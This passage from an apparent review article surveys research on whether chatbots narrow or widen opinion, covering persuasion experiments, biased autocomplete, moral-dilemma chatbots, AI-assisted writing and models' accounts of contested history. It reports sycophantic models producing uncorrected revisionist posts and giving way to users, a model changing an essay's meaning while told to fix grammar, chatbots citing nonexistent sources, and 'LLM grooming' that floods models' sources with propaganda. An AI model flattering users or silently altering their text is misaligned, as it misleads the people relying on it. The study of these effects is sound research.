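The researchers also asked directly for the revisionist account, for example by requesting a social media post that defended a country against "false accusations". The failure rate rose to between 80.7% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 96.9% (Mistral 7B). Even Qwen3-32B, which failed on only 13.9% of neutral requests, failed on 94.5% of these. These are older models, and newer ones may fail less often.

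In part, this measures whether models follow instructions. Someone who asks for a one-sided post does not necessarily believe it, and a teacher might want an example of propaganda to discuss in class. But a person who already believes the distorted version could get a fluent defence of it with no correction. In the earlier formula, the model would be fully sycophantic (s = 1), so using it would not reduce the disagreement between people who accept the evidence and people who reject it. Anyone who later came across the post would not see the request that produced it.

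## Do people's opinions converge after they use a model?

Experiments have found that talking to a chatbot can change people's average opinions, sometimes for weeks. Few researchers have checked whether the spread of opinion also falls. Those who checked mostly found that it didn't fall, or even that it rose, unless they had designed the chatbot to bring people together. But most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, and hardly any concerned philosophy or history.

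### A comparison with deliberative polls

The most direct test is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which compared talking to a chatbot with taking part in a deliberative poll. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens about an issue before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another.

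Hewitt and colleagues wanted to judge a chatbot's influence without first agreeing on which way opinion ought to move, so they looked for a fair process to compare it with. They argue that if discussion among informed citizens is a legitimate way to change people's minds, a chatbot that moves opinion in similar directions is less worrying than one that moves it in other directions. They accept that a chatbot could produce the same changes by a different route, and they do not want developers to train models to match the polls.

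The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and took 65 policy proposals from four polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 concerned taxes, benefits, voting or energy, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models (versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek), and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, chatted about travel.

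Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the discussions probably caused it. All six models had about the same effect.

However, the spread of opinion narrowed in the polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points on average. It widened after the chatbot conversations, where the standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the proposals about US politics and by 0.10 on those about chatbots. The polls also brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together, while the chatbots left that gap almost unchanged.

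#### What the result rules out

The rise in spread was statistically significant, but the discussions may not have caused it. For example, answering the same questions twice could have made people more definite, whatever they talked about in between. Comparison with the control group is a fairer test, and that difference had a p-value of 0.07. If discussing policy had no effect on spread, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment does not establish that chatbots widen disagreement.

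The result is better evidence against narrowing. If the spread rose more among people who discussed policy than in the control group, as it implies, a p-value of 0.07 means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends only slightly below zero. If everyone had moved just a twentieth of the way towards one fixed answer, a standard deviation of 3 points would have fallen by 0.15.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast with the polls, because a chatbot agrees with people more readily than a fellow citizen with opposing views does. Their data do not confirm this. The opening message, which asked the chatbot to act as a discussion partner while the user explored their own views, may also have mattered. The chatbot probably gave most participants a less direct judgement than if they had asked whether a wealth tax is a good idea.

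Opinions could still converge over months or years. If each conversation reduced the standard deviation by 0.01 points, the change would be too small to detect here, but 100 conversations could reduce it by a whole point if every change lasted. An average over 65 proposals can also hide convergence on some and divergence on others. Only about 85 people in the control group rated each proposal, which is too few to detect such changes on individual proposals. An experiment that surveyed two separate groups once would need roughly 3,100 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5% difference in standard deviation on one question.

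The results may not apply to other kinds of question either. Many Americans know where their party stands on voting by mail, which probably makes their opinions on it harder to change. Fewer have thought about whether morality is objective, and someone with no settled view has little to weigh against a chatbot's answer.

### When the model gives way

A person's and a chatbot's opinions can also converge during a conversation because the chatbot changes its position. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, asked 266 Americans for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A third then read a statement arguing against their opinion. The others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, after the researchers had told it to take the opposite side. In half of these debates, the chatbot also had personal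 details about the user, such as their age, occupation and initial opinion.

On a five-point scale, people who read the statement changed their answers by an average of 0.75 points in one direction or the other. Those who debated the standard chatbot changed theirs by 0.87 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers asked the chatbot to rate the topic in light of the conversation, its rating had moved further, by 1.19 points from the position they had assigned it. The gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, from 3.46 points to 1.71.

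The chatbot shifted its position more than the person did in 62% of the conversations that ended with the two sides closer, and the person shifted more in 31%. The results were similar when the chatbot had personal details, although it moved slightly further toward the person's view. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated how much.

The chatbot mostly moved towards the middle, as several models did in Ko and Geiping's debates. It may have shifted its position easily because it was playing a role, and a model might be more likely to keep its default answer.

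A sycophantic chatbot, which gives in when users disagree, should do little to narrow opinion across a population, but one that opposed every user and kept disagreeing could narrow it faster than a neutral one. Suppose two people at 2 and 8 on a 0–10 scale each move a tenth of the way towards the position they read. If both read arguments for 5, the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 5.4. If the first reads arguments for 8 and the second reads arguments for 2, it shrinks to 4.8.

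In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to one of three types of chatbot before a group discussion. Those whose chatbot opposed their views changed their opinions more than the other participants did.

But opposition may have little effect on the people at the extremes, who contribute most to the spread. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were easier to persuade, while those with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched. This could change the average without reducing the spread. If five people answer 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and a chatbot persuades only the middle three to move up by a point, the average rises from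 5 to 5.6, but the standard deviation rises only from 3.2 to 3.3.

A short conversation with a chatbot can reduce disagreement if someone has built the chatbot to do so. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people spent six minutes discussing American support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had instructions that an ordinary chatbot does not have, including a list of arguments for more moderate positions. Participants who talked to that version became less polarised, and a weaker effect remained a month later, but only among certain participants.

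### Biased autocomplete

People can also pick up a model's opinion without asking for it. Autocomplete software suggests the next few words as someone writes, and those words may favour one side of an argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for or against social media. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

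*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, fracking and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were closer to its position. Most had not noticed the bias. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggestions.

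The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports that warning participants about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. The autocomplete suggestions also had more influence than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text, which implies that both writing with the assistant and the arguments themselves contributed to the effect.

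*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from a set that the biased assistant had already filtered. They then worked those ideas into their own tone, experiences and reasoning. The researchers caution that their study cannot establish cause and that a more neutral assistant may not have the same persuasive effect.

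#### A shift in the average

The researchers describe participants' opinions as converging towards the AI's position, which can happen without participants agreeing more with one another. Suppose opinions on a five-point scale have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. An assistant then argues for 5, and the average rises by half a point. The standard deviation falls to 0.9 if everyone moved a quarter of the way towards 5, but stays at 1.2 if everyone moved up by half a point.

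The reported shift fits either pattern. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the spread of opinion with and without the assistant, or check whether the people who started furthest from its position moved most. If people with extreme views become entrenched, opinion will narrow less than it would under the first pattern.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would shift the average opinion but would not necessarily make opinions less varied.

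The experiments also used deliberately biased assistants. An ordinary assistant probably has a milder slant on most issues, so its effect on any one piece of writing may be much smaller than half a point.

### Moral dilemmas

Very few experiments have measured the spread of opinion on moral, philosophical or historical questions. A Yale University experiment on history, discussed below, addresses part of this gap. The closest experiment in moral philosophy is *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which reports standard deviations as well as averages.

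Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology and the other from utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that aims for the greatest overall well-being. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and, after each discussion, judged whether the action was appropriate.

In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone leads to the better overall outcome, so it is acceptable under utilitarianism but not under deontology. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be justified under either theory. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations. Someone who rejects harm in both sets gets a high deontological score, while someone who accepts it only when it produces a better outcome gets a high utilitarian one.

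The second of the two experiments had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The table gives each group's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Group | Deontological score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | −0.18 (0.81) | 0.01 (0.77) |
| Deontological chatbot | 0.45 (0.82) | −0.59 (0.82) |
| Utilitarian chatbot | −0.28 (1.20) | 0.62 (1.04) |

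Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory by about 0.6 points, but neither made people's scores more alike. Scores varied about as much among people who talked to the deontological chatbot as in the control group, and clearly more on both measures among those who talked to the utilitarian one. A standard test of variances suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

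The first experiment found a similar pattern among 124 people, who judged the dilemmas alone, with a chatbot a week later, and alone again two weeks after that. Seven of the eight standard deviations measured during or after the chatbot discussions were higher than at the start, and one was slightly lower.

The utilitarian chatbot may have increased the spread of participants' scores because some accepted its reasoning and others resisted it. Part of the increase for deontological scores may come only from how they are calculated. The formula divides by a number that gets smaller as the utilitarian score rises, so small differences in people's answers have a larger effect.

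Each of these groups talked to only one chatbot. If half of a population used the deontological chatbot and half used the utilitarian one, the standard deviation of utilitarian scores would be about 1.1, compared with 0.77 without a chatbot. Chatbots with different moral outlooks could therefore increase disagreement.

Two weeks later, people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot retained about 80% of the increase in their utilitarian score, and those who had talked to the deontological one retained about 70% of theirs. If ordinary chatbots have similarly lasting effects, small changes could accumulate over many conversations.

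The effects may have extended to issues that the chatbots never discussed. In the second experiment, participants also rated 11 new government policies, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and greater freedom to have an abortion. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's deontological inclinations, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no equivalent effect for the utilitarian chatbot. The estimate relies partly on a correlation between moral scores and policy views, so it is weaker evidence than the change in the scores themselves.

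Lyu and colleagues gave each of the two chatbots a moral theory to defend. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a dilemma may get a less consistent argument, or a summary of both theories.

### Writing with a model

The evidence of convergence is much better for writing than for thinking. When people write with a model's help, the opinions others read could become more alike even if the writers' own opinions do not.

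#### Style and meaning

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. Three of their collections, which contained Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, ran from several years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to at least a year after it. In all three, the complexity of writing became less varied after the release. On Reddit and in the abstracts, a rise in AI-written text also helped predict a later fall in variety. These results suggest that chatbots contributed to the fall, but the abstracts were already becoming more uniform before 2022, and the study had no comparison group of writers without access to chatbots.

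The researchers also had three models rewrite texts people wrote before ChatGPT. Rewriting generally reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50%. The meaning seemed to change much less, since 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

However, opposite statements can score almost as high, as the pair about Claude Shannon did, so a rewritten text could soften or even reverse an argument and still get a high score. The test also compared each text only with its own rewritten version, so it does not show whether different writers' ideas became more alike.

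Rewriting could also make writers seem to agree more than they do. Software that predicts authors' traits from their writing was six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts, and it more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. Readers who rely on similar cues might make the same mistake.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose a different pattern: AI makes wording more varied while the underlying ideas converge. They tested this by comparing personal statements from before and after chatbots became available, written by 372,793 applicants to four American universities. The two accounts are compatible, because variety in complexity is different from variety in vocabulary. People who ask a chatbot for ideas also use it differently from those who ask it to polish a draft. The Supreme Court restricted the use of race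 in American admissions in 2023, so chatbots may not explain every change in what applicants wrote.

#### Arguments in essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found changes in meaning that a similarity score could miss. They asked three models to revise 86 essays about self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021. The students' own revisions shifted the meaning in various directions, while the models' revisions all tended to shift it in the same direction, often towards support for self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. A Claude model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

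Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Of these, 27 relied on it heavily, while 28 used it for less than 40% of the text or not at all. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among the heavy users than among people without access. The other 28 wrote essays similar in content to those of people without access.

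This is one of the few experiments on a philosophical question, but it is weak evidence that models change people's opinions. The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Those without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write the essay. If light users took no side about as often as people without access, access alone raised the share of neutral essays by only about a third.

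Heavy users reported that their essays were less in their own voice, so some may have kept opinions that their neutral essays did not express. Readers would still encounter fewer essays that took a side.

Written opinion can narrow without becoming more neutral. In Kim and colleagues' debates, models usually took a side, but they often made the same argument for it. Even when the researchers had models produce more varied essays, a typical model covered only 50–55% of the distinct main arguments that human writers made. It often missed narrower arguments that depended on a particular situation, and these could be the first to disappear when people let a model choose their argument.

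A model can also change the standards people use to judge things. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human reviews with reviews that detection software had classed as AI-written, using papers submitted to a major AI conference that had one of each. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. They commented less often on clarity and relevance, and more often on whether other researchers could reproduce the work. If many reviewers relied on the same model, they would apply a narrower set of standards, although the study did not measure how much reviewers disagreed.

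#### Creative work

Most experiments on whether AI makes people's work more alike have studied creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI, and found that using AI made different people's work slightly but consistently more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter version of the analysis, reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the group without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

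Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the homogenising effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. A question about what caused a war may be more like the transport problem, since it has a limited number of plausible answers. But the analysis covered ideas, designs and creative writing, and people can borrow an idea for a story without changing their opinions.

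A few of the studies gave participants a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary because it rests on so few studies. If it holds up, AI affects the ideas people have on their own as well as the text they produce with its help. Researchers could test for this effect on opinions by asking people to write about a contested question with a chatbot, and then about a related question without one.

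## What happens when people learn their own history from a model?

A model's short account of a historical event can shift readers' opinions about politics today, even when its facts are right. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this at Yale University on 1,912 people who roughly matched the US population. Each participant read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups that campaigned in 1968 for universities to teach the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities.

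Each person read one of four versions, assigned at random. One came from Wikipedia, lightly edited to match the length of the others. GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, one liberal and one conservative, they first gave it a set of survey answers with that leaning to adopt as its own. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

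| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default effect is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. The team deliberately chose little-known events. Karell explains in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that many people already have firm opinions about events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a short text would probably not have changed their minds. Using little-known events limits the result less than it might seem to, since most people know little about most of their country's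 past.

The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right. The default version had no significant effect on any of the three groups, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that it had none. It did have an effect when the groups were combined, so each group may have been too small to show it, but the default result is less secure than the liberal one.

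Shu and colleagues compared average opinions but not how widely opinions varied. Their results by ideology suggest that the liberal version left the gaps between groups about the same, while the conservative version may have widened them, neither of which is homogenisation. Even with standard deviations for every group, the experiment could not have shown whether a shared account narrows opinion, because the Wikipedia readers also all read the same text. Testing this would require another group who read nothing, or who each read a different source.

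The experiment also used only two events and one model from 2024. When the researchers had GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, it again tended towards a liberal framing, whether or not they told it to act as a historian. Other models may have a different slant or none.

### Remembering more

People also remember more facts from a model's summary than from a human one. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) first gave 193 people either a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle strike or a post about it by experts at the University of Washington. A second experiment, apparently with the same participants as the opinion study, compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia. In both, readers of the AI summary did better on a factual quiz, by 0.48 standard deviations. The benefit appeared at every level of income, education and digital literacy.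 It did not depend on whether the summary had a political slant or whether readers knew an AI had written it.

The AI summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on standard readability measures, which may explain the difference. In the first experiment, the researchers also told ChatGPT which facts to include, which gave it an advantage. They quizzed people straight after the reading in both experiments, so they did not measure what people remember a month later. Still, the two Yale results together suggest that a clear, factually accurate but slanted summary can teach people more facts and shift their opinions at the same time.

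### Collective memory

A group's memory of its past can differ from what historians have established. Collective memory is the version of the past that a group shares and passes on. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) cites the psychologist Henry Roediger's description of it as "history as people remember it". People can share the memory of an event they didn't live through, because texts, monuments and rituals can pass it on.

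Guey and colleagues draw on four theorists of memory and nationalism to interpret their findings on disputed inventions. The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs argued that people remember the past within frameworks that their present society supplies. The historian Pierre Nora studied "sites of memory", such as museums, banknotes and anniversaries, which make one version of the past official. Benedict Anderson described nations as imagined communities, in which shared media, beginning with print, let strangers think of themselves as one people. Michael Billig added that much of this happens through routine, barely noticed references to the nation, which he called banal nationalism.

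A chatbot supplies a framework for understanding the past, repeats some versions more than others, and reaches strangers who will never meet, all in answers to ordinary questions. Guey and colleagues emphasise that chatbots, unlike monuments, give users no sign of whose memory they are consulting.

Psychologists have found that conversation can make people's memories converge. When someone retells a shared experience, listeners become more likely to remember the details they hear and to forget related ones the speaker leaves out. If a model recounts the same few episodes of a war to millions of people, their memories of other episodes might fade in the same way. This extrapolates from experiments on people talking to one another, usually about material they had all learned. The forgetting effect would not apply to a student asking about an unfamiliar war, because it requires prior knowledge.

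#### One teller for many nations

Schools and newspapers have tended to make people within a country remember the past in similar ways, while keeping those memories different from their neighbours'. A model with users in many countries could also reduce the differences between countries.

A community settles on a version of its past by arguing over curricula, monuments and anniversaries. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) points out that a language model instead tends to promote the interpretations most common in its training data, unless developers intervene. The history people learn from a model may therefore depend more on how much a group has published online than on what its members have agreed to remember.

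#### A minority's account fades

The Sámi are an Indigenous people whose homeland covers northern parts of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In *Whose story wins?*, Pelevina and Mervaala (2026) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's chatbot questions in Finnish, Swedish and English about colonialism, climate policy and NATO. Asked about the main colonial actors in the region, the chatbots mostly listed states and the Lutheran church. The answers covered the forced assimilation of the Sámi but seldom gave the Sámi's own perspective, and only DeepSeek mentioned groups that had resisted.

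Those perspectives appeared when a question mentioned Indigenous peoples, as one about NATO did, but they were largely missing from answers about the oil industry or NATO's enlargement in general. On forestry, Mistral's chatbot wrote that companies work closely with the Sámi "to ensure fair and transparent practices", which is how the industry might describe itself.

Pelevina and Mervaala interpreted the answers themselves, revised their questions between rounds and did not measure how often each perspective appeared. A question about colonial actors also invites a list of colonisers. They did not compare the answers with Nordic textbooks, which might leave out just as much. Even so, the contrast between the questions shows that the chatbots could produce Sámi perspectives, but mainly for people who already knew to ask, and a Finnish pupil who has never heard of the assimilation policies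 is unlikely to ask.

Less famous events may fade from memory as well. In September 2023, Makhortykh and colleagues collected 666 answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Even the best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the researchers' expert-based account only about half the time. The chatbots usually answered correctly about Babyn Yar, where the Nazis murdered around 33,000 Jews in two days, but did worse on lesser-known massacres and pogroms. These error rates are out of date, but the gap between famous and obscure events may remain, since newer models also have more text about the famous ones to learn from.

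#### Each nation gets its own account back

South Korea's National Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, where kimchi comes from. According to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025), the answer in Korean described it as a signature Korean food. The answer in Chinese gave its origin as China, not Korea, and the answer in English described it only as "related to Korea". The agency was not a neutral tester, since it was warning its government about a foreign product, but AAP's *DeepSeek excessively collects personal data* reports that Reuters corroborated DeepSeek's responses.

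The agency also asked about the Northeast Project, a Chinese history programme that Koreans accuse of distorting the region's past. DeepSeek called the project legitimate in Chinese and English, but in Korean it replied that neighbouring countries had various perspectives. It also described the Dano festival as Korean when asked in Korean, and as Chinese when asked in the other two languages.

If people believed these answers, Koreans and Chinese would keep their separate versions of the past. Neither group would learn from the chatbot that the other version existed, except on the Northeast Project, where the Korean answer acknowledged a dispute. English-speaking readers elsewhere would get the Chinese version of two of the three subjects. Opinion could therefore become more uniform in the rest of the world while Koreans and Chinese disagreed as much as before.

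The agency found that ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, gave the same answers in every language, so training on many languages does not inevitably make a model's answers differ between them. But language did affect which names models mentioned in the earlier evidence on inventors, which suggests that this consistency does not extend to every subject.

#### A foreign account replaces the local one

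In October 2023 researchers at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial version of a Chinese-language chatbot. When asked to name "our country's leader", it answered Xi Jinping, the president of China. It also gave the national day as 1 October, which is China's, instead of 10 October. The academy soon withdrew it. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), the researchers had refined Meta's Llama 2 using text they had converted from mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, told the Taipei Times (2023) that Chinese web content had caused the problem.

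The converted text looked Taiwanese but still contained a mainland view. Anyone in Taiwan could see that Xi was the wrong answer, but a mainland slant on the island's decades under Japanese rule would be harder to notice, particularly for someone reading about the period for the first time.

Models can also displace the accounts of people whose property ended up abroad. In an example from *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025), a model explained why an American museum has some of the Benin Bronzes, artworks from a kingdom in what is now Nigeria. The model emphasised that the museum had bought them and played down that British forces had looted them. Both facts are part of the history, but a museum would presumably prefer to lead with the purchase. This single example does not show how often models do this.

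Letting models search the web may not restore the local account. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that models use less local and less diverse news there than search engines do. That study is about news, but people looking for recent history rely on many of the same outlets.

### Textbooks, broadcasting and Wikipedia

Standardised history is much older than language models. State schools have long taught generations from the same books, and national broadcasters later gave most households the same account of a war or a coronation. Judging chatbots fairly requires knowing which of these sources they replace.

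| Source | Usual audience | Who decides the account | What a critic can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| State textbook | A country's pupils | Officials, authors and publishers | One printed text |
| National broadcaster | A country's households | Editors, sometimes under state control | A recorded programme |
| Wikipedia | Readers of one language edition | Volunteer editors | The sources, past versions and editors' arguments |
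| Chatbot | Users in many countries and languages | The developer, through its choice of data, training and instructions | Answers that users or researchers have saved |

A chatbot may produce less uniform memories than a single compulsory textbook, because its answers vary with the question and pupils can ask it for another point of view. It could make memories more uniform in a country where pupils now read several competing books. No experiment described here has compared a class taught from a textbook with one that asks a chatbot.

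One advantage of a printed text is that a class can criticise it together. In a report on how American textbooks portray Asians (Stanford University, 2025), the education researcher Patricia Bromley suggests that teachers point out the books' omissions and use them to discuss how people create national narratives. This is harder with a chatbot because 30 pupils may get 30 slightly different answers, and someone has to compare them to see what they all leave out.

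Wikipedia, with around ten billion page views a month, is the closest precedent for learning history from a model. It also gives many people the same account, and its language editions can preserve national disagreements, as the Romanian and Hungarian articles on the Battle of Posada do. But readers can see who changed an article, when and on what evidence. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell contrasts this with the opaque development of chatbots and calls chatbot companies' ability to shape opinion unsettling.

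When Karell and colleagues searched Google for the Seattle General Strike, an AI summary appeared above the link to Wikipedia. They note that Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic and attributes this to generative AI, which uses its articles to write summaries that people read instead. If having fewer readers eventually leads to fewer volunteer editors, the models could weaken a source they depend on.

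#### Scale, authority and authorship

Audiences this large existed before language models, but a single decision now has a wider reach. A developer that changes a model's training can alter its account of both Romania and Hungary in every language it supports, whereas Romanian volunteers can rewrite their article without changing the Hungarian one.

Chatbots can also sound authoritative without giving readers much reason to trust them. Pelevina and Mervaala found that all three chatbots sometimes gave "general knowledge" as the source of their answers. ChatGPT occasionally scored countries from 1 to 10 on their responsibility for obstructing climate policy without citing a source. When DeepSeek answered without searching the web, it often cited sources that did not exist.

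Makhortykh and colleagues identify a further kind of authority in the moral judgements that chatbots often add to their answers about atrocities, such as calling them horrific or stressing the duty to remember. Few people would object to these judgements, but if a model condemns some massacres and describes others neutrally, users may learn a ranking of victims that nobody chose. Using the same phrases for every atrocity, however, can make very different events seem alike.

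A textbook's author, or the ministry that approved the book, can at least defend the choices in it. A chatbot's answer results from millions of documents, the judgements of people who rated replies, and the developer's instructions, so perhaps nobody chose its version of the Seattle strike. A label stating that an AI wrote the text does not show where the slant came from.

### Attempts to steer the account

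Governments and companies can try to choose the version of history that models give. China has gone furthest, with rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. According to Global Voices, the rules require output to reflect core socialist values and forbid content that undermines national unity. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. So a Chinese chatbot may adapt its answer about kimchi to the language of the question but give the official answer in every language on subjects that matter more to the state.

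The United States has taken a narrower approach. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met certain principles, including prioritising historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order did not govern what chatbots tell the public, although a company might prefer to adjust one model for all its customers.

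A team led by the Lucy Family Institute at the University of Notre Dame tested AI systems with more than 3,500 prompts in seven languages about the Vietnam War, the Yugoslav Wars, Portugal's colonial wars and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It reports that the systems invented content, confused chronology and favoured whatever was common in the data. The team wants the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to set up an independent board that would publish a yearly Historical Accuracy Index.

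Such an index could be useful for checking dates and casualty records and for catching invented events, but it would be much riskier for interpretations. Someone would have to decide whether an answer that presents two views of the Yugoslav Wars is accurate or evasive, and researchers already disagree about when balance counts as an error. If developers trained their models to score well, the board's view could become the default answer for everyone. An index that penalised models for presenting a contested interpretation as settled would avoid some of this danger.

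#### Writing for the models

Outsiders can also try to influence a model through its sources. Pelevina and Mervaala describe LLM grooming, in which someone floods the internet with propaganda in the hope that models will learn or retrieve it. Researchers disagree about how well it works. One audit found that Western chatbots sometimes repeated Russian narratives, while a later one found little evidence of grooming and attributed such answers to gaps in the available information. A chatbot that finds only one detailed source on an obscure event may repeat it, whoever wrote it. Companies do something similar to grooming when they tailor their websites so that chatbots will use them.

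#### National models

Some countries would rather build their own models than rely on foreign ones. Taiwan's science council began work on TAIDE in April 2023, months before Academia Sinica's embarrassment. The developers started from Meta's Llama models and added text from Taiwanese government bodies, newspapers and universities. Feng (2024), in *Why China, and now Taiwan, are making their own chatbots*, puts the budget at about $6 million. The first version had more than 6,000 downloads in half a month, according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. Commercial chatbots have far more users, though each TAIDE download could support an application that many people use. Lee, who also worked on TAIDE, argued that Taiwan might not be able to compete with the largest models, but people would at least have a choice.

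A national model can keep a country's account of its history from being displaced and still narrow the range of opinion within the country. Government documents and major newspapers are likely to favour some versions of Taiwan's past over others, and they may leave out local communities, just as many answers about the Nordic countries leave out the Sámi.

Tibetans could learn their history from two competing models. In March 2026 the company CHOKNOR launched DeepZang in Lhasa. The model works in Tibetan, Chinese and English, according to Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026). Tibetan Review quotes the company's chairman as hoping to prevent "the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values" among people who want to learn about Tibetan history and politics. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, objects in *DeepZang* that an earlier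 Tibetan search engine, Yongzin, also promised to preserve Tibetan culture but followed the Chinese government's line on sensitive topics. Yongzin's record is a reason to be suspicious of DeepZang, but it doesn't show how DeepZang answers questions.

Tibetan exiles in Dharamshala, India, had already produced a model called Monlam AI, according to StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam Vs China's DeepZang*. If Tibetans in China used DeepZang and exiles used Monlam, the situation would resemble the earlier case of two camps with their own models, except that a government may decide which model one camp can use.

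#### Grokipedia

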